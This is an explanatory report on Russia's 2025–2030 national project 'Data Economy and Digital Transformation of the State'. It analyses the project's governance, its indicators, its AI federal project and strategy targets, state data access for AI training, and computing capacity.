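# Russia's National Project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" (2025–2030)

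## What is the national project, and where did it come from?

"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" is the Russian government's main spending programme for digital policy. It runs from 1 January 2025 to the end of 2030 and succeeds the Digital Economy programme, which ended in 2024. In Russia, a national project is a multi-year government programme with its own goals, indicators and federal budget line, tied to goals that the president sets by decree. Data Economy has nine component programmes, called federal projects, which range from rural internet access to official statistics. One of them deals with artificial intelligence.

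### How a national project works

A national project is a set of federal projects that the Russian government draws up to meet national goals. The president sets these goals by decree, most of them with a numerical target and a year. Each federal project has its own activities, deadlines and funding. An official document called a passport sets out every project's goals, indicators, deadlines, managers and funding.

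The government's drafting rules, *Порядок разработки национальных проектов, федеральных проектов и ведомственных проектов* (2025), specify what national and federal projects must contain. A national project has to reflect the decree goals it affects and translate them into "socially significant results", meaning changes the public should be able to notice. Each indicator needs a value for every year up to the target year. A federal project adds activities, checkpoints that confirm their completion, funding for each activity by year, and a monthly plan for its indicators.

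For example, the decree's goal for internet access is fast broadband for 97% of households by 2030. The result the public should notice is a low-orbit satellite network that provides fast internet across the country. The indicator is the share of households with access, which is planned to reach 93.7% in 2025. The federal project "Internet Access Infrastructure" has to meet that target.

The rules also make officials at or above the level of ministry department head (or deputy head of a subordinate organisation) personally responsible for indicators. These officials rank below the project's manager, often a minister, and its curator, the deputy prime minister responsible for the whole project.

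The passport of a national project may not contain state secrets or confidential data, but the passport of a federal project may. Secrecy therefore cannot justify withholding the national project's passport, although parts of the passports of its nine federal projects could lawfully stay closed. The finance ministry's brochure on the 2025 budget, *Бюджет для граждан* (2024) ("Budget for Citizens"), includes a public summary of the project, with its goals for 2030 and planned indicator values for 2025–2027. Unlike a passport, the summary does not name managers, describe activities or give yearly values after 2027.

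### The Digital Economy programme

The earlier programme's full passport is public. The presidium of the Presidential Council for Strategic Development and National Projects approved it in June 2019. The 102-page document, *Паспорт национального проекта "Национальная программа "Цифровая экономика Российской Федерации"* (2019), backdates the programme's start to October 2018 and sets its end at 31 December 2024.

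The programme had three goals. The first was to increase spending from all sources on the digital economy from 1.7% of GDP in 2017 to 5.1% in 2024. The second was to create secure, fast infrastructure for moving and storing data, open to all organisations and households. The third was for state bodies, local authorities and organisations to use mainly Russian software. The programme began with six federal projects, covering regulation, infrastructure, staff, information security, digital technologies and digital public administration. A federal project on AI followed in 2020. Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov was curator, and Konstantin Noskov, then head of the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry), was manager.

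### From the presidential address to the launch

President Vladimir Putin gave his annual address to the Federal Assembly on 29 February 2024 and approved a list of instructions for carrying it out on 30 March. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a regulatory news item, he named the new national project in point 8 and promised it at least 700 billion rubles from the federal budget. The money was for investment in Russian IT, digital platforms in all key sectors by 2030, support for firms that make data-storage and data-processing technology, and more online public services, partly using AI. In point 9, he ordered new national projects for "technological sovereignty" and included the data economy among their fields. Officials had until 1 September 2024 to comply.

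Decree No. 309 followed on 7 May 2024. It set seven national goals for 2030, with a further horizon of 2036. The seventh is the digital transformation of state and municipal administration, the economy and the social sphere. The project exists to fulfil this decree, but it already had a name and a minimum budget five weeks earlier.

The government then wrote a plan for reaching all seven goals, the *Единый план по достижению национальных целей развития Российской Федерации до 2030 года* ("Unified Plan"). It divides the digital goal into eleven targets. The budget brochure lists ten of them as goals of the national project, and the eleventh, moving at least 80% of organisations in key industries to Russian software, only as an indicator. The project also serves the separate goal of "technological leadership". The Unified Plan lists it among the projects that should raise the revenue of small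 technology companies sevenfold between 2023 and 2030.

### The nine federal projects

| Federal project | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internet Access Infrastructure | Extends fast broadband to more households, including by satellite |
| Digital Platforms in the Social Sphere | Develops shared digital systems for social services |
| Artificial Intelligence | Supports the development and use of AI |
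| Digital Public Administration | Puts public services online and moves civil-service recruitment to a single platform |
| Domestic Solutions | Replaces foreign software with Russian software in the state sector and key industries |
| Applied Research and Advanced Development | Supports applied research and new digital technology |
| Cybersecurity Infrastructure | Protects state systems and internet traffic, and pools data against fraud |
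| Personnel for Digital Transformation | Trains people for IT work |
| State Statistics | Develops official statistics |

The budget brochure gives only four of the nine federal projects their own indicators: internet access, public administration, domestic solutions and cybersecurity. For the other five, including AI, it lists funding but no indicators, so a citizen who relies on the brochure cannot tell what would count as success. The passports of these five projects may well contain indicators, since the drafting rules call for them.

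Local work under the project is often modest in scale. The government of Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, says in *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project* (2026) that it plans new mobile base stations in 79 villages of 100 to 500 people in 2026. Tatarstan's residents also take part in "Code of the Future", a federal IT training scheme supported by the national project.

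### The main goals for 2030

Most of the headline goals are percentages. The table shows the 2030 targets and the planned values for the first three years. The 80% target for key industries comes from the Unified Plan, and the rest of the figures come from the budget brochure.

| Indicator | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with access to high-quality fast broadband | 93.7% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 97% |
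| Russian share of software in state bodies and state companies | 74% | 77% | 81% | 95% |
| Organisations in key industries that have moved to Russian software | 50% | 54% | 59% | 80% |
| Mass public services available online | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Public services provided proactively or at the moment of application | 14 | 25 | 51 | at least 100 |

"State companies" here means companies in which the state holds more than half of the capital, and their affiliates. "Mass" services are the socially significant ones that many people use.

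The target for online services was almost met when the project began, with only three percentage points to gain between the 2025 plan and 2030. The software targets are harder to meet. The plan requires state bodies and companies to gain 3.5 points a year up to 2027 and nearly 5 points a year after that. For key industries, the required pace rises from 4.5 to 7 points a year. The fastest growth is therefore planned for after 2027, the last year for which the brochure gives figures.

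The 2019 passport set a target of broadband for 97% of households by 2024. The new project starts from a lower figure and aims to reach 97% in 2030. The old indicator counted households with broadband, while the new one counts households that could get a high-quality, high-speed connection, including by satellite or mobile. Because of this change, the lower starting figure and later date don't prove that the 2024 target was missed. The software indicators can't be compared directly either. The old programme's target was for Russian products to make up 90% of state authorities' software spending in 2024, whereas the new indicator measures the share of software in use. The new indicator is stricter because an office can buy only Russian programs and still run old foreign ones for years.

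Early results are close to plan. The Tatarstan government's page, from June 2026, reports that 93.7% of households nationwide have broadband access, the figure planned for 2025. It also reports that the project met 99.91% of its targets by the end of 2025, but does not explain how officials calculated that number.

The project aims for investment in Russian IT to grow twice as fast as GDP, and for satisfaction with the work of civil servants and social-sector staff to rise by at least half. It also aims to raise a "data market maturity index" from 14.4% in 2025 to 40% in 2027. Other goals are to secure "network sovereignty" on the internet and reduce losses from online crime.

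### What digital maturity measures

Digital maturity, the first goal on the list and the hardest to define, is the official measure of how far government and key sectors have moved to shared digital platforms and data-based management. Under the decree, it requires most transactions to run automatically on a single platform for each sector, officials to use data to manage, and faster adoption of big-data processing, machine learning and AI. The Unified Plan relies mainly on building platforms, such as "My School", "Universities" and "Smart City", and improving the information systems that federal agencies use for services and inspections.

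The maturity indicator is a cumulative percentage that rises from 20.0% in 2025 to 25.3% in 2026 and 30.7% in 2027. The budget brochure gives these values without a formula, so their meaning is unclear. If 20% is the share of transactions that already run on the platforms, four fifths have yet to move. If it is an average of scores for different sectors, a strong result in education could hide a weak one in health care. If it is based on the number of finished platforms, it doesn't measure whether anyone uses them.

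The value for 2030 is missing too. At the pace planned for 2025–2027, a little over five percentage points a year, the indicator would reach about 47% in 2030. That looks low for a goal of achieving maturity and automating most transactions. Either the plan relies on much faster growth after 2027, or the official threshold for "mature" is well below 100%.

The goal covers state and municipal administration, key sectors of the economy and the social sphere, but the indicator's title leaves out the economy. This may just be loose editing. If it is not, the figures would not cover industry or agriculture. The brochure also does not assign the indicator to any one of the nine federal projects, which makes it harder to trace a bad result to its cause.

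### Who runs the project

Dmitry Grigorenko was the responsible deputy prime minister until October 2026 and also headed the government staff. The Unified Plan lists him as the official in charge of digital maturity, and Мамров (2026), in *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России*, confirms that he oversaw digital policy as a whole. On 22 October Putin dismissed him and gave the post to Irina Okladnikova, as the business daily Коммерсантъ reported in *Путин снял Дмитрия Григоренко с поста вице-премьера — главы аппарата кабмина* (2026).

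On 30 October Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin redistributed his deputies' duties and gave the digital portfolio to Dmitry Chernyshenko rather than Okladnikova. CNews' *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026) describes this as a return, since Chernyshenko had overseen the field before. ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026) lists his new responsibilities, which include this national project, state policy on AI, the digital ministry and Roskomnadzor (the communications regulator). They exclude the digital side of state inspections and supervision.

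Chernyshenko was formally appointed curator on 18 November. The appointment covers the national project and, by name, all nine federal projects, according to ПРАЙМ's *Чернышенко будет курировать нацпроект "Экономика данных"* (2026). In practice, it confirmed for each project what the October decision had already settled. The larger change was that the project's curator no longer runs the government staff. He also oversees two other national projects, one on youth and children and one on tourism.

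In the same decision, Mishustin also approved the transport minister as manager of the transport national project and deputy ministers as managers of its federal projects. For the data project, Коммерсантъ's *Мишустин утвердил кураторов и руководителей нацпроектов* (2026) names only the curator.

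## What must the project deliver on AI, and how does that follow the national AI strategy?

The national AI strategy sets the president's AI goals for 2030: five times as many AI graduates as in 2022, 80% of employees using AI in their work, and 11.2 trillion rubles of economic benefit. The government has created two federal projects to carry it out. The first, created in 2020, ran until the end of 2024, and the current one began in 2025 as part of the Data Economy project. Most of the results officials have published concern research papers and training. Since 2025 the government has focused more on getting companies and state bodies to use AI.

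### The national AI strategy

Putin approved the national AI strategy by decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that simulate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, match or exceed the results of human intellectual work. Its goals are a better quality of life, national security and a competitive economy, including leading positions in AI worldwide. To meet these goals, it sets six tasks covering research, software, data, hardware, trained staff (with public awareness), and regulation.

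The decree required the government to approve a federal project on AI by 15 December 2019, report to the president every year, and include funding in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030, but it did not specify an amount. CSET (2019) criticised the strategy for its vague measures of progress and its lack of concrete deadlines, a budget or means of enforcement.

Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024 revised the national AI strategy with about 40 pages of amendments (TASS, 16 February 2024). The new text attributes the revision partly to sanctions and to market changes in 2022 and 2023. According to DataGuidance, it also defines large generative models and "strong" AI. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) notes a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI development in a wider programme.

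The revision also answered part of the 2019 criticism by giving the strategy numbers. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* lists most of them:

| Measure | 2022 baseline | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| University graduates in AI, per year | just over 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Economic sectors ready to adopt AI | 12% | 95% |
| Employees using AI in their work | none given | 80% |
| Investment in AI technologies | 123 billion rubles | 850 billion rubles |
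| Services for developing and introducing AI, per year | 12 billion rubles | at least 60 billion rubles |
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion rubles | 11.2 trillion rubles |

The strategy also sets targets for public trust in AI and for computing power. Some of the measures are weaker than they look, because a sector can be "ready" for AI without using it, and an employee who asks a chatbot one question a month could count as using AI at work.

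### How the 2020 AI federal project put the strategy into practice

A government commission approved the first project's passport on 27 August 2020, eight months after the decree's deadline. The passport, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), names Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator and Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, as manager. The project ran from 2021 to 2024.

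It supported at least six research centres a year, working on subjects that included strong AI, trustworthy system software and ethics. By the end of 2024 it was to give grants to 569 small companies, put 580 projects through accelerators (support programmes for new ventures) and fund 50 pilot projects through the Skolkovo Foundation. It also planned to retrain 41,000 school teachers and 3,360 university lecturers, and to create 10 bachelor's and 40 master's programmes.

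The passport has six indicators. The last column matches each one to the 2030 targets above, which the government set more than three years later.

| Indicator in the 2020 passport | 2019 | 2024 target | Related 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers at top-rated AI conferences, per year | 33 | 90 | None in the table above |
| Federal agencies with AI and dataset work in their digital plans | 0% | 100% | Sector readiness, in part |
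| AI specialists trained, per year | 650 | 4,241 | AI graduates |
| Size of the AI community | 100% | 200% | None |
| AI developers with state support, running total | 0 | 1,199 | AI services, indirectly |
| Satisfaction with working conditions in Russia among people interested in developing AI | none | to follow once a method existed | None |

No indicator covers GDP, investment, employees' use of AI or public trust. Hardware and regulation, two of the strategy's original six tasks, also have no indicator.

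The target for supported developers reveals little. Its total of 1,199 is the sum of 569 small companies, 580 accelerator projects and 50 pilots, and the targets for 2021 and 2023 add up in the same way. The indicator therefore seems to count awards, so a company that won a grant and then joined an accelerator would count twice. The pilot grants went to customers who wanted to try AI, though the indicator's title mentions only developers. A company that took a grant and failed also counts as much as one that found buyers.

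The research results beat their targets easily. Минобрнауки's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, from the science ministry, reports 111 papers at top-rated conferences in 2024 against a plan of 90, and 165 articles in leading journals, also against 90. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78 against a plan of 56. (An h-index of 78 means that 78 papers have at least 78 citations each.)

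The h-index target was too low to be a useful test. A year earlier, Минобрнауки's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения* had already put the index at 76 in the citation database Scopus and 84 in Web of Science. An h-index also tends to rise without new research, because old papers continue to be cited. The conference count, which more than tripled in five years, is better evidence because it restarts each year and the papers have to pass international review.

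### What the current AI federal project has to deliver

Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), a consulting firm's memo, describes the current project as continuing the strategy, with more weight on training and on gradually introducing AI in public administration and industry. The finance ministry's budget brochure lists no indicators for the project, but officials compare some results with a plan, so at least part of the work has yearly targets.

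The main measure for AI research is a programme of research centres that is older than the project. *Искусственный интеллект в России* (Гохберг, Туровец, Вишневский and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field from the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, describes the programme as extending to 2030.

*Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (Васильева, 2026) reports new figures on training AI specialists, which the government released on 24 November 2026. Universities produced 8,500 AI graduates in 2025, 20% more than planned. Almost 9,500 students at 22 universities in 13 regions were taking part in "Top-AI", a scheme for high-level specialists such as developers, data architects and researchers. The government gave no Top-AI target to compare with that number.

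More than 1,000 schools now offer a specialised extracurricular AI course for years 5 to 11. The 2020 passport set a broader target, that 100% of pupils would take an AI module by 2024. Because a module is much smaller than a specialised course, the new figure does not show whether schools met that target.

In government, federal agencies and regions draw up their own programmes for introducing AI. www1.ru's *The President of Russia instructed to support regions* (2025) reports that Putin ordered the government to advise regions on using safe AI on shared digital platforms, and gave Prime Minister Mishustin until 15 May 2025 to report back. The digital ministry is also testing Russian AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They are meant to help officials analyse laws, documents and data.

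### What the graduate figure counts and misses

The strategy's target for graduates is the easiest to track from year to year. The number of graduates reached 8,500 in 2025, beating the plan by 20%, which implies a plan of about 7,100. To reach the target of 15,500 in 2030, the number has to grow by about 13% a year. It nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the target looks achievable.

The number of new AI specialists depends heavily on which degrees officials class as AI. The 2020 passport's plan for 2022 was 2,434 new specialists, including people who took supplementary courses. The revised strategy's baseline for the same year is over 3,000 from universities alone. Either the first project far exceeded its plan or the revised strategy uses a wider definition. If the definition is wider, a university could add to the total by renaming a degree.

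The indicator also doesn't measure how good graduates are, whether they work in AI or whether they stay in the country, which matters because Russia has lost skilled staff to emigration since 2022. It excludes people who retrain in mid-career. The Top-AI students can't be added to the 8,500 because they are still studying and many will be counted as graduates in later years.

Even if the project meets its goal for training AI graduates, their number would fall well short of the forecast growth in AI specialists. *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (Дранев, Кучин and Миряков, 2025), an HSE forecast, projects that the number of AI specialists in Russia will rise from 74,700 in 2025 to 186,600 in 2030, an increase of about 112,000. If the number of graduates climbs steadily to 15,500 a year by 2030, universities will produce about 63,500 between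 2026 and 2030. That covers little more than half of the increase, even if every graduate takes an AI job in Russia and no specialist retires or leaves.

### Is the economic effect real?

On 14 May 2024 Chernyshenko said that AI had already brought the Russian economy more than 1 trillion rubles, and that the figure would exceed 11 trillion by 2030. TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln* reports the claim but does not explain how the figures were calculated.

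The strategy's figure for 2022 is 0.2 trillion. If the two numbers measure the same thing, the effect grew fivefold in about a year and a half, which is hard to believe for a yearly contribution to GDP. It would be less surprising if the trillion were a cumulative total, which grows even when the yearly benefit does not. "Economic effect" might also mean the savings and extra sales that companies attribute to AI, rather than a contribution to GDP.

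The strategy seems to have turned an existing forecast for 2030 into a goal. TASS (2023) quotes Mishustin as saying in September 2023, five months before the revised strategy appeared, that AI would add over 11 trillion rubles to GDP by 2030. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* gives a government experts' estimate of up to 11.3 trillion. Институт развития информационного общества's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024) puts the effect of carrying out the strategy at "up to" 11.2 trillion, whereas Chernyshenko treats 11 trillion as a minimum.

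HSE's forecast defines its measure more clearly. Дранев and colleagues define AI's effect as an increase in the value added by each sector, and project 11.6 trillion rubles in 2030 and 46.5 trillion in 2035. They used data from 2024 monitoring under the first AI federal project. Their result is close to the official target, but a projection cannot confirm that AI had produced a trillion rubles by 2024.

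It also assumes very high returns. HSE expects organisations to spend 765 billion rubles on AI in 2030, which is 10% less than the strategy's investment target. For each ruble spent that year, there would be about 15 rubles of added value. For manufacturing in 2035, HSE expects 7.7 trillion rubles of added value and 128 billion of spending, a ratio of about 60 to 1. Part of the return would come from earlier investment, and AI built into ordinary equipment may not appear in the spending figures. Still, ratios this high suggest that the estimated effect of AI includes gains that would also require new machinery, reorganised work and better data. Almost half of the effect in 2030 falls under "other" types of economic activity, which makes the estimate harder to check.

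A convincing test would compare similar companies with and without AI, subtract what the technology cost them, and publish the method. The government has begun to collect relevant data. According to HSE's AI portal, Dmitry Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, announced a survey of organisations and state bodies as the basis for the strategy's indicators. A survey can show how many organisations use AI, but it is much less reliable for measuring how much they gained, because respondents have to guess what would have happened without it.

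### The move towards adoption

The government has reason to focus on adoption. bne IntelliNews reports that a third of Russian companies already use AI, but Гохберг and colleagues found that demand came mainly from large businesses. They blame high prices, staff shortages and limited basic digitisation in some industries. Дранев and colleagues expect mass adoption only by 2035, five years after the strategy ends.

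In 2025 the government decided to set up an AI development centre. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government*, it works as a nationwide project office within the government's Analytical Center. It identifies successful AI systems, helps other organisations copy them, and coordinates work by the state, business and regions. Grigorenko was put in charge of it. HSE already hosted a national AI development centre with a very similar name, so reports about "the AI centre" can refer to either.

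In April 2026, Putin met officials and heads of IT companies in the Kremlin to discuss faster adoption of AI, as Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports. He also ordered the government to write a national plan for introducing AI.

CNews' *Минцифры получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would let the digital ministry coordinate all measures for introducing AI. The cabinet was due to consider it on 3 November, four days after Chernyshenko took over the digital portfolio. The economic development ministry had managed the 2020 project, so the amendment would move the lead on AI policy to the digital ministry. It could also reduce overlap between the separate AI programmes of agencies, regions and the development centre.

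The government announced the draft national plan on 24 November. Its main task is to put AI to use in the economy and produce practical results, such as better goods and services, faster work and lower costs. One part deals with AI agents, which the government wants to use first in public administration and later in other fields.

For now, the plan is separate from the AI federal project. The announcement, as Васильева reports it, doesn't mention the federal project or any change to its indicators. Any such change would have to go into the project's passport. Both the plan and the project cover training and the use of AI in government. If the final plan has its own targets, officials will need to say which document a result counts towards. Otherwise, they could count the same graduate or AI system under both.

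### Catching up or leading?

According to Kesarev's memo, the current project's indicators follow a model of "catch-up development", and Russia, unlike the United States and China, does not present itself as a global front-runner in AI. The indicators are also meant to offset the damage done since February 2022 by sanctions, export restrictions, a sharp fall in venture investment, the break-up and restructuring of large technology companies, and emigration.

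Official descriptions of Russia's aim in AI vary. The 2019 strategy calls for leading positions worldwide, while Chernyshenko said in 2024 that the government wanted Russia to remain one of the leaders. Gokhberg and colleagues describe the national aim as a world-class Russian scientific school. They cite strengths including a strong mathematical tradition and domestic large models such as Sberbank's GigaChat, but also a lack of technology for making advanced chips, too few specialists and limits on international cooperation. Russia also faces well-funded competitors. Gokhberg and colleagues report that five American technology companies spent about $227 billion on research and development in 2023, and five Chinese ones about $47 billion.

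The published targets fit Kesarev's reading better, because nearly all of them compare Russia with its own past. None of the targets in the revised strategy's list above measures the quality of Russian models against foreign ones, so Russia could reach 15,500 graduates and 80% of employees using AI while falling further behind other countries. The target for conference papers comes closest to an international test, but it was set as a number of papers rather than a place in a ranking.

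The government's planning documents also use "leadership" in a narrow sense. The *Единый план по достижению национальных целей развития Российской Федерации до 2030 года* places AI under the national goal of "technological leadership", where the stated task is to secure technological independence and create new markets. Russia could do both with AI systems weaker than the foreign ones they replace.

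## How does the project supply data and computing power?

The national project supplies data mainly by getting state bodies to clean, describe and share the records they already hold. A law signed in July 2026 is meant to give developers of approved Russian AI models access to these records, and the digital ministry wants the detailed rules to take effect on 1 March 2027. The project does much less to supply computing power. The government dropped a separate federal project for this before the launch, and Russia's largest known AI machines belong to Yandex and Sber.

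### How government records become datasets

Federal agencies, regions and municipalities keep their records in separate databases. To make these records usable elsewhere, the Unified Plan calls for a common quality standard, standard data-management software and "data showcases" (selections of records that other systems can query). The government expects these tools to create new kinds of state data for commercial organisations. It also plans a trusted platform for exchanging and analysing data.

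Much of the work runs through the Unified Information Platform of the National Data Management System. Officials use it to manage the quality of state data under a digital ministry order of June 2025, *Порядок управления качеством государственных данных*. Regions also register datasets for AI there. An official manual, *Предоставление отчётности по показателю «Количество наборов данных для искусственного интеллекта»* (2025), sets out the procedure:

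1. A region collects data from its own and municipal databases, such as footage from city safety cameras.
2. Staff remove duplicates, mark missing values and arrange the data in lists, tables or hierarchies. A set needs at least 100 images, videos or audio recordings, or 300 texts or number series.
3. An official fills in a card and an "AI passport", which cover the data's source, size, location, possible uses and terms of access.
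4. Reviewers approve the card or return it with comments.

The platform receives a description of the dataset, while the data itself can stay in an ordinary password-protected cloud drive. Each region writes its own terms of access. The manual also tells officials to leave the "publish on the portal" box unticked, so an outside company may have trouble finding out that a registered dataset exists.

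The number of datasets counts towards a rating of the officials who run digital transformation in the regions. Labelled and unlabelled sets count equally, although labelling (marking what each picture or text contains) takes far more work. Officials can therefore improve their rating with many small, unlabelled sets that nobody uses. Three hundred short texts may be enough to test a simple classifier but would add almost nothing to training a large language model.

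*Обмен информацией между государством и бизнесом требует полной стандартизации* (Семенов, 2026) quotes specialists who describe deeper problems. Konstantin Smirnov of KORUS Consulting says that even a single large organisation may calculate the same indicator in several ways. Nikita Malov of the analytics company Dovod blames the lack of common reference lists, without which a program treats one item as two after a small change in its name. He wants every dataset to include a record of what changed in its structure and why. The AI passport records when a region last updated the data, but its required fields do not include a history of structural changes.

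### Anonymised personal data

The government also collects data from business. Since 1 September 2025, every organisation that processes personal data has had to supply anonymised datasets to a state information system when the digital ministry asks for them, according to *Mandatory anonymized personal data sharing* (Kuznetsov, 2025). Anonymising means removing or changing details so that a record no longer identifies a particular person. Government decree No. 1154 (2025) sets the requirements and permitted methods, which the government agreed with the Federal Security Service.

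The system is known as the "State Lake". According to www1.ru's *Rules for transferring personal data of foreigners to "State Lake"* (2025), it is meant for economic analysis, AI training, and decisions in emergencies such as a quarantine or a terrorist attack. The business association Digital Economy, which has more than 30 large organisations as members, asked the government to exclude foreigners' data collected outside Russia because it was worried about confidentiality and trouble with international companies.

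The rules come from law No. 233-FZ of August 2024. DataGuidance reports that the law forbids processing regional datasets where this could harm people's health, rights or morals, the environment, or national defence. It also lets organisations in Moscow send anonymised data, including facial images and voice recordings, to the regional system without consent. Faces and voices are especially hard to anonymise because they can identify someone even after the name is removed.

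### Who may train AI on state data?

Law No. 243-FZ, which Putin signed in July 2026, opens state data to developers of "sovereign" and "national" AI models, according to Life.ru's *Путин подписал закон о разработке и внедрении ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). A sovereign model uses only Russian components. A national model may build on open foreign ones, but a Russian company has to create it and train it in Russia.

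On 27 November the digital ministry published draft by-laws for public discussion. They would give these models access to state data, except information containing secrets protected by Russian law. Those secrets include medical, tax and banking secrets, so some of the most valuable records would probably stay closed.

Коммерсантъ reports that, for a model to gain its status, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would check that it complies with the law and with "traditional values". The digital ministry would then verify the application and send it to the security agencies for approval, and a commission on digital development would make the final decision. Approved models would enter a public register, and their developers would have priority for state support.

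This order favours companies that already have a model, because status is granted to a model but developers need data before the model is finished. Sber or Yandex could apply with an existing system and use state data to train the next version, while a new company would first have to train a model on other data. The final rules could avoid this by letting developers apply at the design stage.

Researchers can also use the regional datasets, since supporting research is one of the register's stated purposes, but they have to meet each region's terms.

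The law also widens access to data that the state does not hold. Гончарук reports in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) that, under the law, training Russian neural networks on publicly available material does not infringe copyright. This provision may matter more for language models than the by-laws do, because public websites probably contain far more text than the regional datasets will.

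### The data industry's hopes and objections

Gleb Shuklin of the Big Data Association, which represents large data companies, set out the data industry's mixed expectations of the project in a 2024 presentation, *Нацпроект Экономика данных*. He hoped for new markets, more financial incentives, trained staff, and higher revenue for Russian data companies as customers moved to local products. Above all, the industry wanted a better balance between confidentiality and access to data.

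The presentation also listed objections:

- The promised 700 billion rubles was less than the 731 billion planned for the Digital Economy programme, even before inflation.
- South Korea and Kazakhstan focus similar sums on data technology, while the Russian plan also covered satellites, microelectronics, city safety and environmental monitoring.
- State platforms could push out commercial ones, although digital platforms bring change only when they work on market terms.

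Shuklin also compared the planned measures with the 16 initiatives in the association's strategy for the data market. Four of them had no matching measure.

Access to data was still a problem in 2026. Anonymised personal data is still personal data under Russian law, which limits what companies may do with it (Сарычева, *IT-компании попросили Минцифры разрешить использовать обезличенные данные для обучения ИИ*). In August the association asked the digital ministry to let companies train AI on such data without people's consent. Antipov (2026), in *«Яндекс», Сбер и VK хотят учить ИИ на ваших данных*, links the request to Yandex, Sber and VK, three of the country's largest technology companies. Businesses also asked for a closed platform where they could train models on state data (Ведомости, *Бизнесу могут упростить доступ к госданным для обучения ИИ*, 2026). In October the ruling party, United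 Russia, proposed a fixed list of state data for AI training, with the same access rules for all Russian developers (РАПСИ, 2026).

The government has accepted part of the criticism. Maxim Kolesnikov, first deputy minister of economic development, said in October that many companies successfully anonymise and resell data inside their own groups, but in a legal "grey zone". Самусенко (2026), in *Колесников: Компании смогут получать лицензии на обезличивание данных*, reports that Kolesnikov's ministry and the digital ministry are discussing whether to set up exchanges where companies could trade data legally, and whether to license organisations to anonymise their own or other companies' data. The November by-laws then met the demand for state data, though Коммерсантъ's account mentions neither a closed platform nor a fixed list.

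Even with legal access to data, the question of who pays to prepare it would remain. Ivan Rodionov of Rodionoff Group told Семенов that companies often see no reason to pay for this work when another company gets most of the benefit. He added that a partner often needs only one confirmed fact or the result of a calculation, rather than a whole database. Federated learning works in a similar way, because a model is trained where the data is stored and only the updates to the model are shared. This would help companies that are willing to cooperate but not to hand over their records.

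### What does the data market maturity index measure?

The project's indicator for all this work is the data market maturity index. The Unified Plan gives its full path:

| 2024 (estimate) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 40.0% | 58.9% | 77.8% | 100% |

Neither the plan nor the budget brochure explains what goes into the index. The brochure lists it under a broad result (introducing big data and datasets in government, key industries and social services) but does not assign it to any of the nine federal projects.

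The index is probably a scorecard. Every planned value from 2025 onwards is a whole number of ninetieths (13, 20, 36, 53, 70 and 90), a pattern that nine components, each scored in steps of 10%, would produce. The estimate for 2024 does not fit this pattern, however, and the components cannot be identified from these figures. If the index is a scorecard, it could rise because officials had approved a standard or launched a platform, even if no company had bought or sold any data.

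Without the method, nobody outside the government can check a reported value or tell whether officials have changed the formula. The method can make a large difference. For example, the Unified Plan's 2025 figure for digital maturity is 45%, more than twice the brochure's, perhaps because the brochure leaves out key industries.

No 2025 value for the data market index appears to be public, and the project's overall result for that year does not show whether the index reached its target. Simpler figures would be more useful, such as the number of companies that received state data and the value of data sold.

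### The state cloud and the missing computing project

The digital ministry's plan of November 2023, which Shuklin reproduces, had ten federal projects. One of them, "Infrastructure for Computing and Cloud Services", was to receive 83.2 billion rubles over six years, about 5% of the total. It was later dropped as a separate project, and none of the final nine has computing or cloud services in its title.

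The most expensive measure in the 2023 plan was GosTech, at 142 billion rubles. GosTech is a common government cloud platform where agencies build and run their information systems from shared components. Its planned cost was higher than that of the entire computing project, so at least part of GosTech must have belonged to another federal project from the beginning.

In the final version, work on the common platform falls under Digital Public Administration, where the brochure lists standard systems for state bodies, with tools that help officials make decisions based on data. The national project therefore still includes government cloud services, but they serve agencies and do not give AI companies or universities computers for training models.

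It is less clear what happened to the rest of the computing project. It would most likely fall under the AI federal project or Applied Research and Advanced Development, but the brochure lists no computing tasks under either. Cost may explain the change, since the ten projects together would have cost about 1.6 trillion rubles, more than twice the minimum that Putin promised three months later.

### How much computing power does Russia have?

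The revised national AI strategy calls for Russian supercomputers to reach a combined capacity of at least 1 exaflops by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. One exaflops is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. Capacity would have to grow almost fourteenfold, or by about 39% a year.

The target is low by international standards. *Суперкомпьютеры для ИИ, науки и промышленности* (Туровец and Марчук, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 the United States had two machines, Frontier and Aurora, that each worked at this level, so Russia's 2030 goal for the whole country is roughly equal to the capacity of one of them.

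The unit also doesn't specify how precise the calculations must be, so it allows flattering figures. Traditional supercomputer rankings measure calculations with very precise numbers, while AI training mostly uses less precise ones, which the same chip can process many times faster. If officials counted the faster calculations, they could report an exaflops with far fewer chips.

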